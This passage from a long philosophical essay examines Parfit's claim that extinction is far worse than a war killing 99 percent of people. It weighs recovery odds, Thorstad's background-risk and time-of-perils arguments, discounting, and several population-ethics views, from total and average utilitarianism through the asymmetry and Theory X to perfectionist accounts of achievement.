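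She then asks how likely it is that a natural disaster would kill everyone before they finished. She uses an annual risk of one in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, and concludes that humanity would have a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovering. If we could use those figures for q, and F were vast, the second difference would be between 32 and 10,000 times the first.

They are too high for that purpose. Her calculation has the survivors go on until they either succeed or die out, which rules out a society that stays poor for good. The risk figure is also favourable. The same study of natural extinction gives an upper limit of one in 87,000 a year when it counts only the history of *Homo sapiens*, and at that rate people who needed 33,000 years would have about a 68 percent chance of getting there. (Both figures are upper limits, so the true risk may be lower.) Rodriguez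 released the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, is also optimistic about recovery. According to A Happier World's video summary of his chapter on collapse, 80 million survivors would match the population of 2500 BC, but they would have machines, buildings and libraries that nobody had then. They would probably recover, though it might take centuries. The main worry is that people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach, and a small population would struggle to industrialise again without it.

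*What We Owe The Future* gives some of the evidence for this in its notes. Australia produces about six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times. Countries that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power contain at least 230,000 libraries. But the notes also include an objection to the comparison with 2500 BC, which MacAskill credits to Matthew van der Merwe. By analogy, MacAskill was quite healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six, but he would surely die if his weight dropped to that now. The notes also describe how the people of Tasmania, cut off by rising seas about 12,000 years ago, gradually lost their bone tools and stopped eating fish. Eighty million people should be able to keep far more knowledge than one island could, provided that they stay in touch.

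Haydn Belfield summarized his book chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* in a comment on the video. He thinks that a collapse with no recovery is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. Worse systems would lower q, which measures the value of future lives as well as their number. If the population recovered fully but lives were only half as good for the rest of history, q would be one half and Parfit's ranking would fail.

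All of this is informed guesswork. According to A Happier World, no collapse in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's people. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade, but with help from the rest of Japan. The evidence makes it reasonable to put q above one half, and so to claim that the second difference is greater, but it does not support ratios in the thousands. Allowing for a 10 to 20 percent loss from stagnation, a worse society or a second disaster gives a ratio between 4 and 9, however long the Earth stays habitable.

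### If the danger never ends

Thorstad's objection concerns F. In *High risk, low reward*, the paper behind his blog post, he observes that many people who think preventing extinction is astronomically important also think extinction is quite likely. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that these two beliefs are in tension, because a species in constant danger can't expect a long future and so has less to lose by going extinct.

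His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Humanity survives to the end of this century with probability 1 − r, to the end of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of each century gives a total of v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

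Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which covers the present century and everything expected after it, so the reduction is worth f × r × v/r = fv. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, because when the risk is higher, a tenth of it is a larger reduction but the expected future is shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

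More hopeful assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century and people cut it by a tenth in this century alone. If the nth century from now is n times as good as the present one, the cut is worth half as much as the present century, and if it is n² times as good, four and a half times as much. If value does not grow but people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain would be five ninths of the present century's value.

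This argument is about the value of *reducing* risk, which Parfit's passage is not about, but it does give us another estimate of F. With five billion people and 70-year lives, a century is worth about 1.4 times W, so at a risk of 20 percent per century F is a little under 6W. If recovery were certain, the second difference would still be nearly six times the first, and the ranking would hold as long as q was above about 0.59. Even with certain recovery, the first difference would become the larger only if the risk reached about 60 percent per century. Parfit's ranking therefore still holds under Thorstad's pessimistic assumptions, though "very much greater" is hard to justify at these levels of risk.

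To find out what would be lost if a war killed everyone tomorrow, we should compare extinction with the future we could otherwise expect, including its dangers. Parfit does write "if we do not destroy mankind", so one might object that he is comparing extinction with a future in which nobody destroys mankind, which would make later risks irrelevant. But his first outcome is only peace, and avoiding one war does not prevent later ones.

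### The time of perils

People who believe that risk is high now can reply that it will fall. Sagan wrote in the 1990s that civilizations that discover powerful technology enter a "time of perils", and that some learn to limit what may be done and pass through it safely. Thorstad agrees that this would preserve the case for reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

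He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century while the dangerous period lasts. If that period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the reduction is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but his formula produces that figure for a later risk of 0.01 percent.) If the period lasts twenty centuries, the value drops to 0.4 of a century, because humanity has only about a one percent chance of reaching safety.

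Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none strong enough. One is the hope, shared by Sagan and Ord, that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the changes one can name are too small. For instance, if a country with five percent of the world's people began to act for everyone's benefit, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but he thinks risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

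In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, which Thorstad counts among the best arguments for the reply, society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their happiness and they have more to lose, so they should shift work towards safety. Risk might rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. Safety research can even add to the danger, since somebody might use methods for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards the Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but no country has much incentive to do so when most of the benefit goes to others.

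The third reason is space settlement. A second planet would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Engineered diseases could travel on the same ships as the settlers. Thorstad leaves aside the further suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one controller in charge of all such risks. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of settlement but shares some of his pessimism. Rendall finds it hard not to suspect that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

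Thorstad's replies leave the hypothesis with little support but do not refute it, and even a small chance that it is true greatly raises F. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1 percent per century, F is about 900W. Someone who thinks this only 10 percent likely, and otherwise expects a risk of 20 percent per century forever, should put F at nearly 100W. The same person would value cutting this century's risk by a tenth at less than two centuries. The doubts therefore weaken the case for reducing risk much more than they weaken Parfit's ranking.

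The time of perils may lower q as well. If humanity has already got through one century of it, survivors who rebuilt the same weapons might have to live through that century again. If the risk in that century is 20 percent, q can be no higher than 0.8, and the second difference can be no more than four times the first. Perhaps the risk would be lower the second time, because the memory of the war would make the survivors more careful than we are.

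Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, extends his criticism to other calculations of this kind, which he says often ignore background risk and changes in population. A simple calculation with Parfit's billion years ignores both, since it assumes that five billion people live on indefinitely and face no threats. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, denies that correcting such errors greatly weakens the case for reducing risk.

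### Discounting

A social discount rate, which economists use to give costs and benefits less weight the later they come, would shrink F much more reliably than any of these dangers. Thorstad mentions that rates of several percent a year are standard in work on climate policy.

At a discount rate of one percent a year, the weight of a benefit halves about every 70 years. Suppose the present generation lives through the next 70 years and everyone else comes afterwards. All later history, even if it never ended, would count for about as much as the present generation alone, so the two differences would be about equal even if recovery were certain. At three percent, the first difference would be about six times the second.

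Parfit rejects discounting for time itself. On page 4 of *Reasons and Persons*, he writes that, within one person's life, a later event may count for less if it is less likely, but "not count for less merely because, if it happens, it will happen later". He takes the same view of later generations, and defends it in an appendix. Economists have other reasons to discount. Later people may be richer, and money we invest now will grow. These can be good reasons to count a later sum of money for less, but they do not make a later person's pain or death matter less.

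Without this premise, the billion years would not help Parfit's argument, because a discount rate of one percent a year gives almost no weight to anything after the first thousand years. But the premise does not answer Thorstad. A constant extinction risk of one percent a year gives later centuries the same weights as that discount rate, and Parfit accepts that less likely events should count for less. Thorstad suggests that people who want to resist extreme concern for the far future could rely on this uncertainty instead of claiming that later lives matter less. They would need to believe that the risk is very high and will never fall.

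### A good future, with nobody to replace us

The condition that q be above one half assumes that F is positive. If later lives were bad on balance and F were large and negative, the order of the three outcomes would reverse, making extinction the best and peace the worst. F is an average over good and bad futures, so Parfit needs to assume only that the good ones outweigh the bad.

He also assumes that extinction leaves nothing of value behind, but another intelligent species might evolve after us and build its own civilization. Suppose we should expect it to achieve a share s of F. When F is vast, the second difference is then about (q − s)F, and the ranking holds only if q is greater than (1 + s)/2. If s is 0.2, q has to be above 0.6, and a q of 0.9 makes the second difference about 7 times the first, instead of 9 times.

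There may be time for intelligent life to evolve again. Estimates in MacAskill's notes put the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees between about 6 and 12 million years ago, around one percent of Parfit's billion years. But a war that killed every human would probably kill the chimpanzees too, and evolution would have to start from a more distant relative. It may also need a great deal of luck. Life has had roughly four billion years on Earth and has perhaps one or two left, so intelligence appeared rather late, as one would expect if it depended on several very improbable steps. The economist Robin Hanson thinks his model of these steps may be compatible with any number from one to seven. Nobody knows how many of them the descendants of surviving rats or crows would still have to take.

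## Whether the argument needs total utilitarianism

The calculations so far have added up the value of lives, as the total view requires. Parfit resisted that view, and readers who share his doubts may wonder whether they should also reject his ranking. According to *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, existential risks have immense stakes on the total view "and many other moral views". To see which others, we can apply several views to the same set of imaginary numbers.

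### Four views of the same war

Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived and died, each with a lifetime welfare of 40 units, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. Five billion people are alive now, and each gets 60 units, or 30 if the war kills them. Another 1,000 billion people, all at 60, will live later unless humanity dies out. This assumes that the survivors of the 99 percent war recover completely.

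*Critical-level utilitarianism*, the only one of the four views not yet introduced, works like the total view, except that we subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 50, a new person makes the world better only if their welfare is above 50, even though a life at 30 or 40 is worth living.

| View | First difference | Second difference | Second difference if future lives are at 39 |
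|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 148.5 | 60,001.5 | 39,001.5 |
| Average | 0.13 | 18.5 | −0.47 |
| Critical level of 50 | 148.5 | 10,001.5 | −10,998.5 |
| Narrow person-affecting | 148.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average view's figures are in units per life and the others are in billions of units, so only the ratios can be compared between rows. With future lives at 60, the second difference is about 404 times the first on the total view, 138 times on the average view and 67 times on the critical-level view. On the narrow person-affecting view, the first difference is 99 times the second, which matches the ranking Parfit attributes to most people.

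On the total view, the 4.95 billion people killed in the 99 percent war lose 30 units each, or 148.5 billion in all. Extinction adds the loss of 1.5 billion units for the last 50 million people and the 60,000 billion units that later people would have had.

The critical-level view gives the same first difference because equally many people live in outcomes (1) and (2), so subtracting 50 for each of them cancels out. The second difference, where the number of people changes, falls to about a sixth of its size under total utilitarianism, because each future life at 60 adds 10 units instead of 60. Oddly, the view also counts each of the 100 billion people who have already lived, at 40 units each, as a loss of 10 units, although their lives were worth living. If humanity died out in the war, its whole history would have a negative value.

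On the average view, peace gives 58.19 units per life over everyone who ever lives, the 99 percent war gives 58.06, and extinction gives 39.52. The war deaths hardly change the average because 4.95 billion people are less than half a percent of 1,105 billion. If nobody were going to live later anyway, the same deaths would lower the average by 1.41, more than ten times as much. So on this view, how bad it is to kill nearly five billion people depends on how many people live after them. This implication is hard to believe, but it helps Parfit's ranking. If the future population were a thousand times larger, the difference between the war and extinction would rise only from 18.5 to 20.5, but the difference between peace and the war would shrink almost to zero, and the ratio of the first difference to the second would pass 100,000.

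On the narrow person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction adds only the 30 units that each of the last 50 million people loses. Parfit argued that this view contradicts itself. On this view, an outcome is worse if it is worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in it. Suppose either Jack or Jill will exist, and whichever does will have a life much worse than nothing. Jack's existence would be bad for Jack and would not benefit Jill, so the outcome with Jack is worse. The same reasoning makes the outcome with Jill worse, so each outcome is worse than the other.

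Parfit also described a wide person-affecting view, on which causing someone to exist with a good life benefits that person, even though it would not have been worse for them never to exist. If the best outcome is the one that gives people the greatest sum of benefits, this view gives the same figures as the total view.

### How good the future has to be

In the last column of the table, the only change is that future people have 39 units each, slightly less than people had in the past but still plenty to make life worth living. On the total view, extinction remains far worse than the 99 percent war. On the average view, extinction is better than the war, because a trillion people at 39 would pull the average down from 39.52 to 39.05. Extinction is also better on the critical-level view, where every future life counts as a loss of 11 units. On both of these views, extinction is better than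 peace as well.

In this example, the second difference exceeds the first only if future welfare is above 0.15 on the total view, 39.7 on the average view and 50.15 on the critical-level view. On the narrow person-affecting view, no level is high enough. Parfit's ranking therefore does not need the total view, but it does need future lives to count and to be good enough. The threshold is lowest on the total view.

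Counting animals could change the ranking even on the total view. Mogensen notes that land vertebrates declined in number by an average of 28 percent over forty years, and marine vertebrates by 22 percent. If people displace a much larger number of wild animals whose lives are barely worth living, the total view might favour the animals, for the same reason that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. He stresses that this is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how well wild animals live.

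The lives of most wild animals would fall below a positive critical level, so the world would be better without almost all of them, and the damage people do to wildlife would hardly count against our survival. Some economists have proposed a lower critical level for simpler animals. But Mogensen points out that a large enough population of ants with lives barely worth living would then be better than a large population of flourishing people.

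### Lives that add less and less

Many people think that a larger population is better only up to a point, and that the world has already reached it. Parfit took this view seriously, but pointed out that even if each extra life adds less value than the one before, the total may still grow without limit. If successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows slowly but without end, whereas if they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it never exceeds 2.

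The comparison of the three outcomes depends greatly on whether such a limit applies to each period or to the whole of history. Parfit discussed a limit within each period. On that view, a century with ten billion happy people may be about as good as larger numbers could make it, but the next century can add as much value again. A billion years contain ten million centuries, and extinction would lose what each of them could have added. So this view also supports the ranking, although it denies that more people at any one time would be better.

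Parfit still rejected it. He thought that we cannot put a limit on how bad suffering is, since one more person's agony is just as bad however many others are in agony. He then imagined an enormous number of future people, all with excellent lives except for one in every ten billion, who has a disease that makes life not worth living. If ten billion people live in each century, the happiness in every century easily outweighs the one miserable life, and the future is very good. But if they all live in the same century, on many Earth-like planets, the value of their happiness reaches the limit while the misery keeps adding up, and the future is very bad.

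The Absurd Conclusion is that the same lives make a very good future or a very bad one, depending only on when people live them. Parfit concluded that the value of happy lives has no limit within a period either.

A limit for the whole of history would avoid this dependence on dates, but Beard and Kaczmarek say in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that this would be almost as absurd. A population that is good on the whole could become bad just because we added more groups exactly like it, with the same small share of miserable lives.

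This would undermine Parfit's ranking. Suppose the total value of happy lives can never exceed that of 100 billion happy lives counted at full value, and that one life in a thousand is as bad as the others are good. Once 100 trillion people have lived, the bad lives cancel out the most that happy lives can ever contribute. With five billion people alive at a time and lives of 70 years, that takes about 1.4 million years. Every century after that makes history as a whole worse, so the rest of Parfit's billion years counts in favor of extinction.

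After giving up the limit, Parfit considered a *valueless level* instead. Extra lives above this level make the outcome better, without limit, and extra lives below it add nothing, even if they are worth living. Unlike a critical level, it doesn't count mediocre lives as a loss. But Parfit saw that it could still favour extinction. If nearly everyone in the future lived just below the level, and one person in ten billion was miserable, extra people would contribute only misery, and with enough people it would be better if nobody lived at all.

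### People and animals our choices cannot affect

On the average view, the value of a new life depends on how many others there are and how well they live. The same is true of the *variable-value views* proposed by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which multiply average welfare by a factor that grows with the population up to a limit. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that these views agree with critical-level utilitarianism when the background population, meaning everyone who exists regardless of what we do, is large enough.

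The average view approximates a critical-level view when the background population is large. Suppose that N individuals exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of c, and we add m people at welfare f. The average changes by m(f − c)/(N + m). If N is far larger than m, the denominator is practically constant, so the change depends only on m(f − c), which is the critical-level formula with c as the critical level. Doubling the number of future people then doubles their value, as it does on the total view.

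The background population may well be that large, because it includes animals. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives a total of 660 quadrillion mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about a thousand times as many. By comparison, if ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, 100 quadrillion will live in the next billion years.

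Adding animals to the example restores the ranking on the average view. Suppose that a quadrillion animals have lived, with an average welfare of zero, and that future people are at 39, the level at which extinction came out better without the animals. Now 39 is far above the average, and the second difference is about 263 times the first, the same as on the total view. A quadrillion is a small fraction of the estimate for mammals alone.

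Tarsney and Thomas also ask how much the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe, if we want the highest expected average. They suppose that present lives are worth 1 unit and future lives 2, that the background average is zero, and that the chance of catastrophe is one half. The present generation should be willing to give up 2 percent of its welfare

- for a cut in the risk of one in a hundred, if there is no background population;
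- for a cut of about one in 200,000, if the background population is 10 trillion;
- for a cut of about one in a billion, if it is 100 quintillion.

Their estimate for past mammals is ten trillion if each animal gets less weight for its shorter life and smaller brain. In that case, the importance of preventing catastrophe is already very high, though it still does not depend on how many people will live later.

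Both results depend on the background average, and we know very little about it. If most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, as some biologists and philosophers suspect, the average is below zero, and adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing would raise it. Tarsney and Thomas think the average could be anything if the universe is full of alien civilizations. If those aliens live much better than our descendants would, human extinction would raise the average. It is difficult to accept that the badness of a nuclear war on Earth depends on the welfare of wild animals and aliens.

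A defender of the average view might reply that we should count only people and animals we can still affect. In the example without animals, this also reverses the verdict on a future at 39, because the average without the past is 30 after extinction and about 39 after the 99 percent war.

But Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both accept this rule, and who know all the facts, can work against each other. Suppose Ann must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead before Bob chooses, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and prefers the one at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to count that person, and three people at 5 raise the average more. Ann wants Bob to create the three people, so she creates the person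 at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 together with the three at 5.

Some views do not agree with a simpler one, however large the background population is. One egalitarian view gives each person less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else. On this view, adding a single excellent life can do great harm. If that life is just below the best that already exist, no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and find it crazy. It would also give us reason to fear a long future of excellent lives.

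### Happy lives that count for nothing

The *asymmetry* is the view that we have reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable, but no reason to create people whose lives would be happy. It seems to favour extinction over the 99 percent war. Suppose one in a thousand of the future people in the table has a life at −10 and all the others are happy. On this view, the happy lives count for nothing and the miserable ones add up to a loss of 10 billion units, which outweighs the 1.5 billion that the last survivors lose by dying.

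This calculation assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing add up to a bad thing. Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts the asymmetry has good reason to deny this. Suppose that one person exists with a welfare of 5. Adding a second person at 1 does not make things worse, since that life is worth living. Giving both people 4 instead would be better than that, because welfare would be more equal and the total higher. So two people at 4 cannot be worse than one person at 5, even though the original person is worse off and the only other change is the addition of a happy life. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can offset bad things.

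It can also cancel out the badness of miserable lives. If we add two people at level 1, things are again no worse than before. It would arguably be better if one of them were at −1 and the other at 5, since one gains twice as much as the other loses. Adding a miserable life along with a happy one then need not make the world worse, and the argument for extinction fails.

But greedy neutrality can cancel out good things as well. Mogensen warns that extinction might then be no worse than survival, even if everyone in the future is happy and we have other reasons to want humanity to continue. The same reasoning undermines Parfit's ranking. We can change the 99 percent war so that the 50 million survivors also die early, losing 30 units each, while a billion later people gain 30 units each. (The later people would need ancestors, but we are only comparing outcomes.) If gains of the same size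 to twenty times as many people outweigh the losses, this is an improvement. Yet the new outcome differs from extinction only by the addition of happy lives, so it is no better than extinction. The 99 percent war is worse than the new outcome, so it cannot be better than extinction either.

With peace in place of the war, the same argument implies that extinction is no worse than peace, which few defenders of the asymmetry would want to say.

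The asymmetry is compatible with Parfit's ranking if it is a claim about what people ought to do. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states it that way: we ought to avoid creating bad lives, but nothing requires us to create good ones. Parfit was ranking outcomes, so one could agree with him that extinction would be by far the worst of the three and still deny that anyone has a duty to create the people who would make the future good. The ranking would then be true but would give less support to a policy.

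Anyone who responds this way must still account for uncertainty, since no parent can be sure that a child will be happy. If a good chance of a happy life does nothing to offset a small chance of a miserable one, it would be wrong to have children at all. Thomas proposes principles meant to make the asymmetry part of a complete theory of what we ought to do. They reduce every uncertain choice to choices without uncertainty, and every choice that affects many people to cases with only one person. The implications of such a theory for humanity as a whole depend largely on what its defenders say about the case of a single child.

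### Extra weight for suffering

The table gives each life a single number, which doesn't show how much suffering the life contains. Suppose a life at 60 consists of 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, the life is worth 40. If it counts four times as much, the life is worth 0, and at five times, −20. A trillion future lives like this would then be a loss of 20,000 billion units, and the main consideration about extinction would be that it prevents this loss.

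Negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, is at the far end of this scale. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart objected that, on this view, it would be good to kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen thinks the objection is not quite valid, because animals would go on suffering after we had gone. The view implies instead that it would be best if all sentient life ended. Few philosophers now defend it, but Mogensen finds something compelling in the idea behind it, that suffering calls for a response in a way that the mere absence of pleasure does not.

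One can keep that idea and give extra weight only to lives that are not worth living. Parfit distinguished between suffering that is compensated by the rest of a person's life and suffering that is not. He thought that uncompensated suffering in an extra life is always bad. For compensated suffering, he suggested a position on which some pain in an extra life well worth living does not make the outcome worse, although it would have been better if that life had contained less pain.

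If extra weight goes only to unredeemed lives, Parfit's ranking is much safer. When a miserable life counts ten times as much as a happy one, extinction becomes the better outcome only if more than one person in eleven is miserable. At a weight of a thousand, about one in a thousand is enough. The ranking can therefore hold even with a large weight if our descendants can make misery very rare.

The South African philosopher David Benatar reached a more extreme conclusion with a different argument. He argues that the pain in a life makes existing worse than never existing, but the pleasure does not make it better, because not existing deprives nobody of pleasure. If he is right, nobody benefits from being born and extinction would be good. Knutsson lists Benatar among the few writers whose work contains much of the answer to the problems of population ethics.

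Mogensen replies by comparing two lives. The first has two mildly pleasant periods and no pain, and Benatar accepts that it is no worse than never existing. The second has one blissful period and one slightly painful period, and it is surely better than the first for the person who lives it. So the second life cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that a little pain now can ever be worth great happiness later.

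These views differ on whether the long-term future will be good or bad on balance, and some people may have no idea which. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we do appear not to know. He finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes work on existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Someone that uncertain should not be confident in Parfit's ranking either, since extinction would be better than 99 percent death if the future were bad.

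### Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion

Someone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion may still accept Parfit's ranking. They object to the idea that enough lives barely worth living could make up for the loss of excellent ones. Comparing the 99 percent war with extinction doesn't involve that tradeoff, as long as the survivors' descendants live well.

They do need some other view on which future lives count, and all the usual candidates have problems. Tarsney and Thomas explain that if the critical level is positive, then for any population of people in misery, some population of people whose lives are all worth living would be worse. Against the average view, Parfit imagined two hells, one in which ten people suffer agony for fifty years and another in which ten million suffer it for fifty years less a day. On the average view, the hell with ten people is worse.

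The average view does not really escape the Repugnant Conclusion either. If a large background population has an average welfare of zero, adding a vast number of people with lives barely worth living can raise the average more than adding a smaller number with excellent lives.

These problems are reasons to doubt each view, but they don't arise in comparing the three outcomes. If you are unsure which view is right, you can still accept the ranking when it holds on every view you take seriously. This requires welfare in the future to be well above any critical level you find plausible, and above the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives.

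Another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to keep adding up welfare but give up the single scale. Mogensen describes a view on which each life has two scores, one for higher goods, such as knowledge and artistic creation, and one for lower pleasures. We add up each kind separately and compare the lower pleasures only if the higher goods are equal. No number of lives with only lower pleasures could outweigh one life that contains higher goods. On this view, extinction is a huge loss if our descendants would have higher goods. This can be true even if their existence would also lead to any number of farm animals with lives slightly worse than nothing.

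Beard and Kaczmarek believe that Parfit was close to a theory of this sort when he died in 2017. They put it together from his last papers and unpublished drafts, and argue that it would have been Theory X. It has three parts:

- the existence of anyone whose life is worth living is good in itself, and this goodness does not diminish as more people exist;
- an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more;
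- the existence of many people with a high quality of life would be better than the existence of any number of people whose lives, though worth living, would be much less good in certain ways.

The last part blocks the Repugnant Conclusion directly. But Parfit also had to stop the series of small steps that leads to it. Suppose everyone in a population is at 100. We raise them to 101 and add a million times as many people at 95, which looks like an improvement. Then we put everyone at 99, which is more equal and gives a larger total. If both steps are improvements, we can repeat them until everyone has a life barely worth living.

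Parfit answered that the second step is not clearly an improvement, because the best lives get slightly worse. He thought there is no exact truth about how to weigh this loss in quality against the gain in equality and total welfare. He admitted that this seems implausible when the loss is so small, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that Theory X supports Parfit's ranking because it counts every future life worth living. Giving excellent lives priority over mediocre ones would not be enough to establish the ranking, since many of the 4.95 billion people who die in the smaller war would also have had excellent lives. The ranking therefore still depends on the number of people.

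It is uncertain how much of the theory is Parfit's own. Beard and Kaczmarek found no version of the book in which he planned to set it out, and they acknowledge that he said little about risk. That omission is serious because, if some goods take priority over any amount of others, even a tiny chance of saving them might seem to outweigh everything else. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that the comparison gradually becomes less exact as the chance gets smaller, but they leave the details for further work.

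They also describe a case in which the ranking fails. The survivors of the 99 percent war inherit what the philosopher Tim Mulgan calls a "broken world". Humanity lasts for millions of years, but nobody's life is ever again more than barely worth living. On Theory X, the difference between peace and the war is then greater than the difference between the war and extinction, because the war has already destroyed the best things in life and no number of lives barely worth living can make up for them.

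On the total view, a long enough future can outweigh any loss. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that the survivors' descendants have only 1 unit each, but that there are 100,000 billion of them instead of 1,000 billion. The total after the war is then about 104,000 billion units, against 64,300 billion after peace. A war that kills 99 percent of people would then be better than peace, as well as much better than extinction. Anyone who rejects the total view for this reason can rely on Parfit's ranking only if the survivors would rebuild a world in which people live well, however many descendants they would have.

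## The argument from future achievements

Some people reach Parfit's ranking without adding up anyone's well-being. They value the ideal goods: science, art and moral progress towards a just world-wide community. Parfit gives their reasoning in a few sentences. Set out in full, it has seven steps:

1. The mere sum of happiness has little value.
2. What matters is achievement in science, art and moral progress, and the highest achievements matter most.
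3. If humanity survives, its highest achievements will come in future centuries.
4. Extinction would prevent them.
5. A war that kills 99 percent of people would probably not prevent them.
6. Losing them would be far worse than everything the smaller war destroys, including some 4.7 billion lives.
7. So the difference between 99 percent death and extinction is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent death.

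Parfit states the first four steps and the conclusion but leaves the reader to supply the fifth and sixth. The sixth is the hardest to defend.

No step in this argument relies on the total view. Two futures could have the same discoveries and works of art, though one had ten times as many people, all equally happy. The larger future would be ten times as good on the total view, but on this argument the extra people would make little difference.

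Someone who gives no weight to the happiness of people who may never exist can still accept the argument. Jonathan Bennett, who held a view of this kind, argued in *On maximizing happiness* (1978) that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will then be miserable, not because misery threatens a possible one. To fit this view, he proposed a rule, which McMahan discusses in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), that whether we must do something depends only on the welfare of the people who would exist if we did not do it. If we let humanity die out, the happy people we might have created will never exist, so under this rule their happiness cannot oblige us to create them. McMahan objected that the rule runs into the Non-Identity Problem, since people who owe their existence to a reckless policy would give us no reason to avoid it.

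Bennett still wanted humanity to continue. In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen quotes Bennett's explanation that history has been an exciting story with "some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Bennett called this a personal preference, so he claimed much less than Parfit did six years later. He sent Parfit comments on half the draft of *Reasons and Persons*, but the book's last section does not mention his essay.

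### Achievement apart from welfare

The claim in the first two steps is that achievements matter for more than the happiness they bring. Knutzen tests this by holding welfare fixed, and thinks a single theory of all physical forces would be worth finding even if later people would be equally well off without it.

Knutzen considers a sceptic who compares this with people holding lights in a huge pattern that would look beautiful from space, but that nobody will ever be there to see. Making the pattern would be pointless. Knutzen replies that the aim of science, understanding nature, has real value, and that the people who take part in it can care about its success. That is a fair reply for science, but it supports only the claim that achievements have *some* value of their own. Step 1 also includes the claim that happiness has little value, which nothing in Knutzen's case supports.

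*Perfectionism* is the view that excellence is valuable in itself. Mogensen illustrates it with Achilles, who had to choose between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home. In Thomas Hurka's version, the good is the full development of the capacities central to human nature. This version fits a billion-year future badly, because human nature may not last that long. If our descendants evolved into something like the Eloi, the childlike people in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, they would not fall short of their own nature, so on Hurka's view there would be nothing to regret. The ideal goods avoid this problem, since a proof or a symphony can be great whatever the nature of the species that produces it.

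### The peak, the sum and the average

It is less clear how to combine many achievements into the value of a whole history. Imagine that civilization has lasted 50 centuries so far, and that the best work of each is worth 10 units. Humanity could now die out, continue for 1,000 more centuries in which the best work of each is worth 8, or continue for only ten more, with the best work worth 10 in nine of them and 20 in the other.

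| What we measure | Extinction now | Long, minor future | Short, brilliant future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest achievement | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The sum of achievements | 500 | 8,500 | 610 |
| The average per century | 10 | 8.1 | 10.2 |

If only the highest achievement counts, the 1,000 minor centuries add nothing. Mogensen reads Parfit this way and calls the view a maximax criterion, which ranks worlds by the best that anyone in them achieves. The reading fits Parfit's phrase "what matters most would be the highest achievements", though "most" implies that lesser ones could matter too.

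The view that only the highest achievements matter is hard to believe as a complete theory. It implies that a world with one Bach would be as good as a world with a hundred composers of the same rank. Once people had produced the greatest work they ever would, it would no longer matter whether they died out. And if aliens have already surpassed anything humans will ever do, human extinction would not lower the highest level of achievement.

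Adding up achievements would make every future century count, and the billion years would matter as much as they do for utilitarians. But enough competent tunes would then be worth more than all of Bach, which is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Mogensen, Hurka thinks that adding is much less plausible for excellence than for welfare. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had given up films for wine in 1980, right after *Apocalypse Now*.

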